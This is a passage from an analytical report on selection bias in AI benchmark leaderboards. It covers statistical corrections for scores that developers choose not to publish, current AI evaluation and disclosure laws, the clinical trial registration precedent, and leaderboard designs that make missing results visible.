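BenchPress's accuracy on hidden scores may not hold for cells that are actually empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid only scores that somebody had chosen to publish. If that choice depends on the score, the empty cells differ from the hidden ones in a way the test cannot detect.

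Suppose the program cannot distinguish between 100 model-test pairs. Half of the true scores are 75 and half are 65. Developers publish all 50 of the 75s but only ten of the 65s, so the published scores average 73.3, and the program predicts 73.3 for every pair. When the analyst tests the program by hiding published scores, the median error is 1.7 points, because most of the hidden scores are 75. But all 40 unpublished scores are 65, so the prediction for each is 8.3 points too high.

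Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge part of this problem. They note that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, which violates an assumption behind the usual mathematical guarantees for matrix completion. They also say that BenchPress extrapolates from the public table rather than predicting what a controlled new test would find. These warnings concern popularity and inconsistent test settings, which are less serious than a developer withholding a score because it is low, since they are at least partly visible.

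The BenchPress data could support a harder test because each record includes the source of the score. An analyst could fit BenchPress to only the scores that developers published about their own models, then predict the scores that only outsiders had published. If the predictions were too high on average, that would suggest that developers leave out their weaker results. The test would be imperfect because many of the outside scores come from competitors' release posts, and competitors may choose comparisons that favor their own models.

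Lin and Lin are more explicit about the limits of their table. They write that unreported results may follow a different distribution from reported ones, and that they cannot identify the process that determines which results developers report. They also ran a stress test on a nearly complete table of 30 model configurations and 143 tasks. Rankings were worse when deletion depended strongly on the scores themselves than when the same number of scores were deleted at random.

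More detailed data don't remove the problem. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, worked with a public store of models' answers to individual questions. It had results for only 15% of model-benchmark pairs, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. Their method compares models by their answers to similar questions, even if the models never answered the same ones. They tested it by deleting scores at random from a smaller, complete table of 45 models and 16 tasks. Its average error on the deleted scores was 7.0 points, compared with 9.6 for ordinary matrix completion. But random gaps are the least harmful kind, and they didn't test the method on any other.

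### Placing models on one scale

An analyst who wants to compare models' overall ability doesn't need to fill in every cell. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α measures how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled and regularly updated version of this method.

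Models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as the tests overlap somewhere. Suppose α is 1 for every test. Model A scores 73% on a test and model B scores 50%, so A's capability is one unit higher than B's. B then scores 27% on a harder test that A never took, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's capability, which makes it equal to A's capability. The predicted score for A on the harder test is therefore 50%.

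Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible results. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They accept that a single number cannot fully describe a model. In their results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

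Such differences matter when developers choose which tests to report. If Anthropic published its coding results and left out GeoBench, the method would overestimate Claude's capability and therefore its GeoBench score. BenchPress's second factor can capture some of these differences, but only if enough similar models have scores on both kinds of test.

Even a small error would matter near the top of the index. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another. An error of 0.1 units would equal about two months of progress and half the gap between first and tenth place. It would hardly be visible over several years of progress, unless developers also became more selective over time.

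Like BenchPress, this method doesn't model the decision to publish, so it assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the missing scores once the published ones are taken into account. Common software for filling in missing data makes the same assumption, according to *Recursive Equations For Imputation Of Missing Not At Random Data* (Phung, Reese and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents an alternative that can handle some data missing not at random, which would include a mathematics score withheld because the coding score was poor, even if the coding score is missing too. The alternative requires that no score directly causes its own absence, so it would not cover a mathematics score withheld because that score was poor.

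### Modelling the decision to publish

The economist James Heckman proposed a correction in 1979 for data in which a value can affect its own chance of being observed. It uses one equation for the decision to publish and another for the score. For a given model and test,

the developer publishes if c + u > 0

score = m + e

Here c and m are the parts that an analyst can predict from visible information, such as the developer, the release date and the test, and u and e are the hidden influences. Heckman assumed that u and e are both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is 1 for u and σ for e, and the correlation between u and e is ρ (a different correlation from the one in Meng's formula). If developers look at their results before deciding whether to publish, ρ is positive, because a surprisingly good score makes publication more likely.

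For two jointly normal variables, e can be split into ρσu and a remainder that is independent of u and averages zero. The remainder has no effect on publication, so it drops out of the average, and

average published score = m + ρσ × E(u | u > −c)

The last part is the average of a standard normal variable above the cut-off −c. To calculate it, integrate uφ(u) from −c upwards, which gives φ(c), and divide by the chance of being above the cut-off, which is Φ(c). So

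average published score = m + ρσ × φ(c)/Φ(c)

The term ρσ × φ(c)/Φ(c) is the amount by which selection inflates the published scores. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10 points, its size depends on how often developers publish:

| Chance of publication | φ(c)/Φ(c) | Inflation of published scores |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.195 | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 0.798 | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 1.755 | 8.8 points |

The inflation is largest where publication is rare, because only an exceptional result then gets published.

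To apply the correction, an analyst first estimates c for every pair of model and test from the pattern of published and unpublished results, which requires a list of the unpublished ones. The analyst then fits the published scores using the visible features and the ratio φ(c)/Φ(c). The coefficient on that ratio is an estimate of ρσ, and the rest of the fitted equation gives m, the score corrected for selection.

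To separate m from the inflation, the analyst needs an instrument. Suppose two groups of models have the same visible features, but developers published 90% of the scores in one group and 10% in the other for some reason unrelated to quality. The published averages are 71.0 and 78.8. The 7.8-point difference must equal ρσ × (1.755 − 0.195), so ρσ is 5, and the corrected average is 71.0 − 5 × 0.195, or about 70. With only the first group, the analyst couldn't tell an average of 71 with no selection from an average of 70 inflated by one point. The formula could still produce an answer, but it would depend entirely on the assumption that the hidden influences follow an exact normal curve.

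### How well the correction works

Howe tested the correction on artificial data with known true values. Each experiment had 2,000 data points, and the chance of observing a point's outcome fell from about 95% to 5% as a visible feature increased. That chance also depended on an instrument and on hidden influences correlated with the random error in the outcome. Howe then produced intervals meant to contain 90% of new outcomes and, for points with a 30% or lower chance of being observed, counted how many outcomes fell inside them.

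The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.9. The bias is measured on a scale where the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Method | Instrument | Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting with the ideal weights | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman's correction in two steps | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman's correction in two steps | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
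| Both Heckman equations fitted together | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Weighting did worse than no correction, even with the ideal weights, which came from the true chances of observation that no analyst of a real leaderboard would know. The few points in the thinly covered region were observed largely because their random errors were favourable, and weighting gave them more influence.

The two-step correction removed almost all the bias when it had an instrument, but was no better than weighting without one. Fitting both equations together without an instrument produced intervals that contained 84.7% of outcomes, but only because they were very wide. The predictions were still wrong by more than one standard deviation of the random error, so an analyst who looked only at coverage would trust the method too much.

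The artificial data suited Heckman's method because Howe generated them with the normal errors it assumes. Howe also removed outcomes from real data on California house prices and wine quality, again in a way that depended on the outcomes and on an artificial instrument. On both datasets, in the regions with few observations, the two-step correction gave better-calibrated intervals than weighting or no correction, but it was less accurate than a model fitted to the complete data. When the hidden influences in the artificial data were unrelated to the outcome, the uncorrected methods worked well. Howe claims no advantage for Heckman's correction in that case, where weighting is also sound and is simpler.

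Howe also applied the correction to result tables from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores from research papers. These tables contain no instrument, and in 8 of the 13 fits the estimate of ρ went to 1 or −1, the most extreme values possible, which is a sign that the data can't determine it. The other five fits differed even in the direction of the bias. For one pair of image-recognition tests, ρ was 0.87, which would mean that researchers tend to report surprisingly good results. For machine translation it was −0.90, which would mean the reverse. Howe presents these figures as a warning about the method, and they should not be used to correct any leaderboard.

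### Where an instrument might come from

Howe suggests using the release dates of benchmarks as an instrument. A developer can't report a test that doesn't exist yet when it launches a model, so dates strongly affect which scores appear. But an instrument must not be connected to the scores in other ways, and these dates are. A model released long after a test may have been trained on its questions, and the developer has had time to improve the model on that kind of task. An analyst could weaken this connection by comparing only models released shortly before and shortly after a benchmark, but there would be few of them.

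Howe also suggests using the page limits of conferences and journals, since researchers with less space report fewer results. This might work for academic papers if those with strict limits were otherwise similar to the rest. It would help little with commercial models, because companies publish most of their results in blog posts and system cards, which have no page limits.

An evaluator's budget could also help correct for missing scores. If a testing organisation runs out of money partway through a randomly ordered list of models, the later models lack scores for a reason unrelated to their quality. Evaluators more often start with the best-known models, though, and then a model's place on the list is related to its score.

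Organisers can create a better instrument by offering help, such as the reminders in the earlier example or free computing time, to randomly chosen developers, so that the offer is unrelated to how good a model already is. The instrument can still fail if developers use the free computing time to tune their models for the test, because the offer then changes the scores. If few developers respond, those with and without the offer will have nearly the same publication rate, and the estimate of ρσ will be too imprecise to use. Organisers who can pay for tests may do better to measure a random sample of the missing scores directly.

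### Testing a random sample of the missing scores

Suppose a table has 1,000 cells, and developers have published 300 scores with an average of 72. The organiser draws 70 of the 700 empty cells at random and runs those tests. The new scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 15. The estimate for the whole table is

0.3 × 72 + 0.7 × 60 = 63.6

The 95% margin of error is

0.7 × 1.96 × (15/√70) × √(1 − 70/700) ≈ 2.3 points

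The final square root accounts for the fact that the organiser tested a tenth of the missing cells. The published average was therefore about 8 points too high. Without the new tests, the true average could only have been bounded between 21.6 and 91.6.

This estimate doesn't depend on why developers left the cells empty. The organiser gave each empty cell a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, whatever its score would be, so each new score can stand for ten missing ones. The calculation is a form of weighting, and its main assumption holds here because the organiser drew the cells at random.

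The sample can also correct predictions from a program such as BenchPress. Suppose the program's predictions for the 700 empty cells average 66, and the true scores in the 70 tested cells average 6 points below their predictions. The estimate for the missing cells is again 66 − 6 = 60. If the program's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error for the whole table falls from 2.3 to about 1.2 points. Bias in the predictions doesn't harm the estimate, because the sample measures that bias.

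The organiser should also rerun a random sample of the published cells. Otherwise the figure of 72 may be too high, because developers used favourable settings or published only the private variant that happened to score highest. The organiser also has to draw the cells after the models are released and run the tests soon afterwards, so that developers can't prepare for them.

Testing a random sample of the missing cells is an affordable way to estimate averages. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. If each cell costs $500 to test, testing 70 cells would cost $35,000, compared with $350,000 for all 700. But a sample of one cell in ten has only a 10% chance of including the worst missing result, so it is a poor way to look for the most dangerous system.

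The main difficulty is developers who refuse to cooperate. Suppose the organiser can test only 56 of the 70 chosen cells, because developers refuse access for the other 14, and the 56 scores average 61. The refusals stand for 20% of the missing cells, or 14% of the whole table. The scores in those cells could be anything from 0 to 100, so the average for the whole table lies between

0.3 × 72 + 0.56 × 61 + 0.14 × 0 = 55.8

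and

0.3 × 72 + 0.56 × 61 + 0.14 × 100 = 69.8

Sampling error adds another 3 or 4 points at each end. The range is still far narrower than the original 70 points, but a larger sample can reduce only the sampling error. The other 14 points depend on the share of developers who refuse, and would rise to 35 if half refused. The organiser also can't replace a refused cell with one that is easier to test, because the sample would then again represent only developers willing to take part.

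Refusals matter most for unreleased models and for the energy use of closed ones, which outsiders can't measure on their own.

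## Rules that require evaluation and disclosure

An organiser who pays to test a random sample of the systems with missing scores still needs their developers to allow it. A law can penalise developers who refuse. But laws on AI evaluation impose several duties, and a developer can often meet all of them without the public seeing a score.

### Four separate duties

A law can require developers to have their systems tested, either by their own staff or by outsiders. It can also require that every covered system be given the same test under the same conditions, and that developers report the results to an authority, publish them, or both.

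Suppose a law requires ten developers to test their models for hacking ability. If each developer picks its own test and publishes the result, readers can't rank the models. If all ten use the same test but send the scores only to an agency, the agency can rank the models, but the public leaderboard gains no scores. A public leaderboard needs both a common test and published scores, while a regulator looking for the most dangerous model needs the common test but not publication.

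### What the current rules require

The table covers the main rules as of early December 2026. The three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is a developer of such a model that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Rule | Who is covered | Dates | Testing | Common test | Report to an authority | Publication |
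|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that supply them in the EU; most open models are exempt from the technical documentation | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Must document testing and its results | No | Documentation, on request | Summary of training content, but no scores |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | As above | Yes, including simulated attacks | Standardised methods, but no fixed set of tests | Documentation on request; serious incidents | No scores |
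| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | July 2025 | For systemic risks, normally with outside evaluators | No | Report on each model with systemic risk | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | January 2026 | As the developer's own framework provides | No | Incidents; risks from internal use | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results |
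| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 | As in California | No | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | No | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| US voluntary framework | Leading developers that cooperate | June 2026 | Government access before release | Not disclosed | Yes | No |

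None of these rules would fill a public leaderboard, because none requires developers to publish scores on a common test.

### The European Union

The AI Act goes furthest on testing. A company whose model poses a systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. This wording allows the tests to improve over time, but it also allows two companies to comply by using different tests. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

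Unlike the state laws, the Act requires documentation of a model's known or estimated energy consumption. The form that accompanies the code of practice has fields for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the amount of computation the model needs to produce a set amount of output. It omits the watt-hours used per query because those depend on the hardware as well as the model. A regulator therefore couldn't reproduce the AI Energy Score from the forms alone, although it could compare models' computing needs.

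Only the Commission's AI Office and national authorities may ask for these energy figures. The public and companies that build products on a model have no right to them. The code merely encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. Most open models are exempt from this part of the documentation, but outsiders can measure how much energy those models use to answer queries. For closed models, the figures may be in a company's files but missing from every public table.

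### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments under that framework and their results. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026 to bring the law closer to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

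In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but the law leaves the choice of tests to each developer. A developer can't lawfully omit the results of an assessment that its framework required, but it can write a framework that doesn't require the assessment. This is still an improvement on a purely voluntary report, because the developer has to publish the framework in advance and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. When xAI dropped the Cybench test from its hacking chapter, readers could only guess at the reason. If a framework had named that test, and dropping it counted as a material change, xAI would have had to explain why.

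The laws also cover far fewer subjects than the missing results do. They address catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. This definition excludes bias, privacy and energy use, so the laws wouldn't fill most of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues counted. The laws don't require developers to publish results for versions they tested and discarded, because the published report covers the model being released.

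These rules cover some models that no leaderboard can include. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public can't see these summaries, because both states exempt them from freedom-of-information requests.

Illinois also requires an audit, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer had to publish.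 The developer must publish the audit report with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit checks compliance, so it doesn't have to measure how safe the model is. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. But an auditor might notice that a developer ran an assessment under its framework and left the result out of its public report, an omission that outsiders can't detect.

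Two smaller provisions in Illinois would help anyone who compiles a leaderboard. Developers must provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, and the state must publish a list of registered large frontier developers. Voluntary leaderboards have no such list, so readers could use it to see which companies are missing, though not which models.

Penalties in New York and Illinois are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.01% of that revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. A large company that expected a bad result to do it real harm might prefer to pay the fine.

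### Federal testing and the bills in Congress

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, described the result as licensing in practice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. A developer that joins testing under such pressure hasn't chosen freely, so its participation is poor evidence that voluntary schemes work.

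The framework gives officials information but adds nothing to a leaderboard. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release details about it, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell which models the government has tested or how. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

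Congress had three major bills on frontier AI before it in early December, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing:

| Bill | Testing | Standards and approval |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal use or release | Models must meet government safety standards |
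| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common test, since one government body would examine every covered model against the same standards. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Neither that announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a duty to publish scores, so the Act would probably keep the regulator well informed but show the public mainly which models the regulator blocked.

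Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and its passage is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through House committees in summer 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The bills can also change a lot before they pass. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported that the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to set uniform national rules and avoid differing state ones. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

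### Do companies that sign a code disclose more?

The EU's code of practice is voluntary. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues' *MÖVE* (2026), a German evaluation of language models for public administration, compared companies that signed the code with companies that did not. It scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions about documentation, with zero, one or two points for each answer and a maximum of 42. The team took most of the questions from the code's documentation form and accepted only public information from providers' websites, model cards and technical papers.

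The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 points, and the 21 others averaged 26.3. The team calls the difference marginal. The signatories' lead comes from one of the 21 questions, which asks whether the provider signed the code and gives every signatory's model two points and the others none. Without that question, the signatories' models average 25.6 and the others still average 26.3.

The signatories scored higher on intended uses and deployment (63.0% of the available points against 46.8%) and lower on computation and energy (5.6% against 16.7%). Of all 39 models, 33 had no public figure for training energy.

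Signing may still have an effect that this comparison hides, because companies chose whether to sign. A company that already documented its models well had little to lose by signing, which would make signatories look better even if the code changed nothing. Other differences would make signatories look worse. The signatories in the sample were Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, all large commercial providers with secrets to protect. The other group contained more research laboratories and other publishers of open models, which reveal a model's architecture simply by releasing it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the code with the effects of being the kind of company that signed. Leaderboards have the same problem when developers choose whether to enter.

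There are so few companies that one can also decide the result. Swiss AI, which did not sign, designed its two Apertus models to comply with the AI Act, and they scored 38 and 32. Without them, the non-signatories average about 25.4 points, slightly below the signatories' 25.6.

Timing is another difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, more than a year before the code existed, so signing can't have influenced what the company disclosed at launch. According to the team's shorter paper on the same benchmark, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), it collected its evidence between March and May 2026. At that time, the Commission could not yet impose fines.

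Most importantly, the study measured public disclosure, which signatories had not promised. They agreed to document these facts and give them to the AI Office on request. A signatory could keep that promise and still get no points for energy. The study is therefore good evidence that the code has not made companies open with the public about computation and energy, but weak evidence about whether they keep better records.

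A fairer test would follow the same companies over time. Suppose signatories' scores rose from 24 to 27 after the code appeared, while other companies' scores rose from 25 to 26. The code's effect would then be about two points, if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers would have to score only models released after the code and leave out the question about signing.

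### What happened when medicine made disclosure compulsory

Medicine had the same problem with missing results and has had a disclosure law for nearly two decades. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, by Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), shows how bad the problem was. Drug makers had to give their trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved, but they did not have to publish them. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals:

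| The FDA's view of the result | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 apparent successes (94%), but the FDA judged that 38 of the 74 trials had succeeded (51%). The duty to report trials to the FDA gave it nearly complete information but did not correct the badly distorted picture that doctors got from the published trials.

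Bounds that account for missing results would still have misled the doctor. Of 74 trials, 48 were reported as successes and 23 had missing results, so the success rate should have been between 65%, if all the missing trials failed, and 96%, if they all succeeded. The true rate was below 65% because 11 of the published results were misleading. Rules that only require developers to publish more would have the same weakness if nobody checks the published scores.

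A US law of 2007 added public duties for most trials of drugs and medical devices, other than the earliest safety studies. It works in three steps:

1. The sponsor registers the trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, no later than 21 days after the first patient enrols. The entry states the main outcome that the trial will measure.
2. The sponsor posts summary results within a year of collecting the last data on that outcome, with some permitted delays.
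3. If the results are late, the FDA can seek a fine, which the law originally set at up to $10,000 a day, and the sponsor can lose federal research grants.

Once a trial is registered, anyone can see if its results page is empty and check whether the sponsor reported a different outcome from the one it registered.

Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law. Sponsors had reported results within a year for 13.4% of them, and by September 2013 for 38.3%.

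Regulators clarified the duties in a rule that took effect in January 2017. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report under the rule. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of them, and for 40.9% on time. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the two teams identified the covered trials differently, but an improvement that large is probably real. Even so, more than a third of the trials were missing results that the law required, and the government had not fined anyone.

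Companies did better than universities in both studies, which suggests that many sponsors were disorganised rather than hiding something. Drug companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines.

Evidence on enforcement is limited because enforcement has been rare. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. It had previously sent a few dozen warning letters, and most of the recipients then complied, which suggests that a letter can be enough. But the FDA chose which sponsors to warn, and the others might have been less likely to comply.

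A group of leading medical journals got a much faster response by announcing that, from 2005, they would not publish unregistered trials. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those five months. The need to publish in these journals motivated researchers more than a fine that nobody imposed. Large customers could have similar power over AI developers if they bought only models with published results, as the organisers of the AI Energy Score asked companies to do.

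Registration may also have changed what trials reported. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) studied large US government-funded trials on heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to name their main outcome in advance. Better treatment of the comparison patients could also explain part of the fall.

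The clinical trial precedent has two limits for AI. A trial begins when the first patient enrols, which is hard to hide, but a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon without telling anyone. Trials also don't use a common test, so the register shows which results are missing but doesn't produce a ranking. A similar law for AI would reveal missing results, but buyers would still need a common test to compare models.

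### Objections to compulsory testing

The most familiar objection is cost. If a required set of tests costs $100,000 in fees and staff time, it would take 0.02% of a developer's annual revenue if that revenue is $500 million, and 10% if it is $1 million. The state laws address this by applying their heaviest duties only to large companies. An authority could also pay for the tests and ask small developers only for access to their models, which they have already given if the weights are open.

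Small developers can document their models well. Apertus, the most transparent model in the German study, came from a smaller provider, but so did the least transparent, a Mistral model that Nous Research had modified. Companies that modify someone else's model usually don't know how the original developer trained it, so a fair rule would put each duty on whoever has the information needed to meet it.

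A harder objection is that developers learn to pass whatever test the law names, much as training on Arena data mainly helped a small model with Arena-style prompts. If a law fixed one public set of questions for years, high scores on it would soon mean little. Authorities can reduce the problem by keeping the questions secret, replacing some every year, and choosing the final set after the developer has submitted its model. The German team withholds six of the nine datasets it uses. But scores from different years are comparable only if some questions stay the same, and developers are most likely to learn those.

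Thresholds leave out systems that matter. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its main training run took

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 3% of the threshold in the three states and a third of the EU's. A threshold based on computation also becomes less suitable as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Its advantage is that a developer knows before training whether the law will apply.

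The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users, even if its training compute fell below the threshold. Rules based on the number of users would be especially useful for public tables because they would cover the models that most people rely on. They would do less about little-used open models with weak safeguards, which attackers can still download.

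### Keeping scores secret but publishing who was tested

Publishing some results could help attackers, such as which model gives the best help with a biological weapon or which safeguards are easiest to break. The state laws therefore allow developers to redact material to protect public safety, security or trade secrets. New York and Illinois both require a developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

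An authority can keep such scores confidential and still publish which models were due for testing, which versions it tested and when, and which developers are late. Suppose the law covers 12 models and the authority has results for 11. It names the developer that has not complied and reports that 4 of the 11 models exceeded a danger threshold, without identifying those models. Readers then know that 4 or 5 of the 12 exceed it. If three developers had instead each voluntarily reported one model below the threshold, readers would know only that between 0 and 9 of the 12 exceed it.

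An official list showing that every developer has a result also makes it harder for a developer to withhold its own by leaving doubt about whether one exists. This works only for results that developers are free to publish, since readers can't infer anything about a score from silence that the law requires.

When few models are tested, the total can reveal which ones exceeded the threshold. If all 11 did, for example, the total would identify every one of them, so the authority would sometimes have to publish a range instead. An anonymous total also tells buyers little about which model is safest. There is much less reason to keep scores secret for ordinary tests of bias, accuracy or energy use, because publishing them helps buyers and gives attackers almost nothing.

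New York will publish yearly reports with anonymous totals of safety incidents starting in 2028, and Illinois will do the same starting in 2029. Neither state's law requires such totals for test results, or a public list of the models that developers have assessed.

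## Designs that make missing results visible and scores checkable

Leaderboard organisers can publish a list of untested systems without waiting for a law. They can also record which tests took place and give outsiders a way to confirm the scores. No single design does all of this, because readers need to check several separate facts:

| What a reader needs to check | Designs that help | What can still go wrong |
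|---|---|---|
| Which systems were eligible | A published list that shows empty cells | The eligibility rule leaves out systems that matter |
| Which tests the developer ran | Registration before testing | The developer runs tests without registering them |
| Whether every result is public | All-or-nothing submission, no withdrawal, limits on private variants | The developer tests elsewhere first and enters only if it expects a good score |
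| Whether the score is genuine | Peer review, random audits, secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs | The score is genuine but belongs to the luckiest of several versions |
| Whether the scored model is the one in use | A fingerprint of the model, checked again on later answers | The developer doesn't offer the check to customers |

### Lists and registers

If a leaderboard lists every eligible system, missing ones appear as empty rows. The organiser should fix the eligibility rule before seeing any scores, and can do so even for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) set such a rule on 25 March 2026. (P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives the desired result.) It committed to testing mid-tier chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that came out after that date and appeared on OpenRouter, excluding "mini",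 "lite" and other special-purpose versions. Six models qualified, and the researchers tested all six. A rule based on price or number of users would leave less room for judgement than "mid-tier" does.

A test register works like a clinical trial register. Before running a test, the developer or evaluator records the model version, the test, the settings and the date.

Registration is still uncommon in AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that research venues don't require it and argues that they should. A protocol for registering AI evaluations, PREP-Eval, appeared in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

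Registered plans can change as long as the changes stay visible. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) proposes registering an evaluation's settings, logging all amendments and keeping negative results. The paper's own project logged 147 amendments and halted four defective runs. This openness is admirable, but such a long log protects readers only if someone reviews it.

### Withdrawing a result

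MLPerf lets companies choose which tests to enter and withdraw results after submitting them. Under its rules as of May 2024, companies register at least eight weeks before the deadline. Half an hour after the deadline, they all receive a summary of the results. Each company must then review at least one other entry, and can file objections that cite the offending lines of code. If the review committee can't agree on an objection, the companies vote, with one vote each, even on disputes about their own entries. Companies can withdraw some or all of their results until 19 days after the summary arrives.

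Competitors review each other's MLPerf results and have the skill and motive to find faults. In the first round of the inference benchmark, in 2019, the review process found about 40 problems in roughly 180 results from the stricter division, and MLPerf published 166 of those results. But the public sees nothing before publication, the committee's discussions are confidential, and the organisers later delete the private files, so readers can't tell whether a company withdrew a result because it broke a rule or because a competitor did better. MLPerf could publish how many results each company withdrew, and why, while keeping the discussions confidential.

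MLPerf is stricter about products that are not yet on sale. A company can enter one as a "preview", but must enter it again once customers can get it, normally in the next round. If the company doesn't, or the product performs worse, MLPerf marks the preview result as invalid. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also require a company that did not submit a product for review to disclose that the product's score is unverified. Neither rule affects a company that runs the benchmark privately and doesn't publish the score.

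Organisers could ban developers from withdrawing results, but this works only if developers have to enter before they know their score. If the questions are public, a developer can run the test privately and enter only if its model does well, so the ban merely replaces withdrawn results with opt-outs. The ban works better when the questions are secret, or on Arena, where a developer can't reproduce the visitors' votes.

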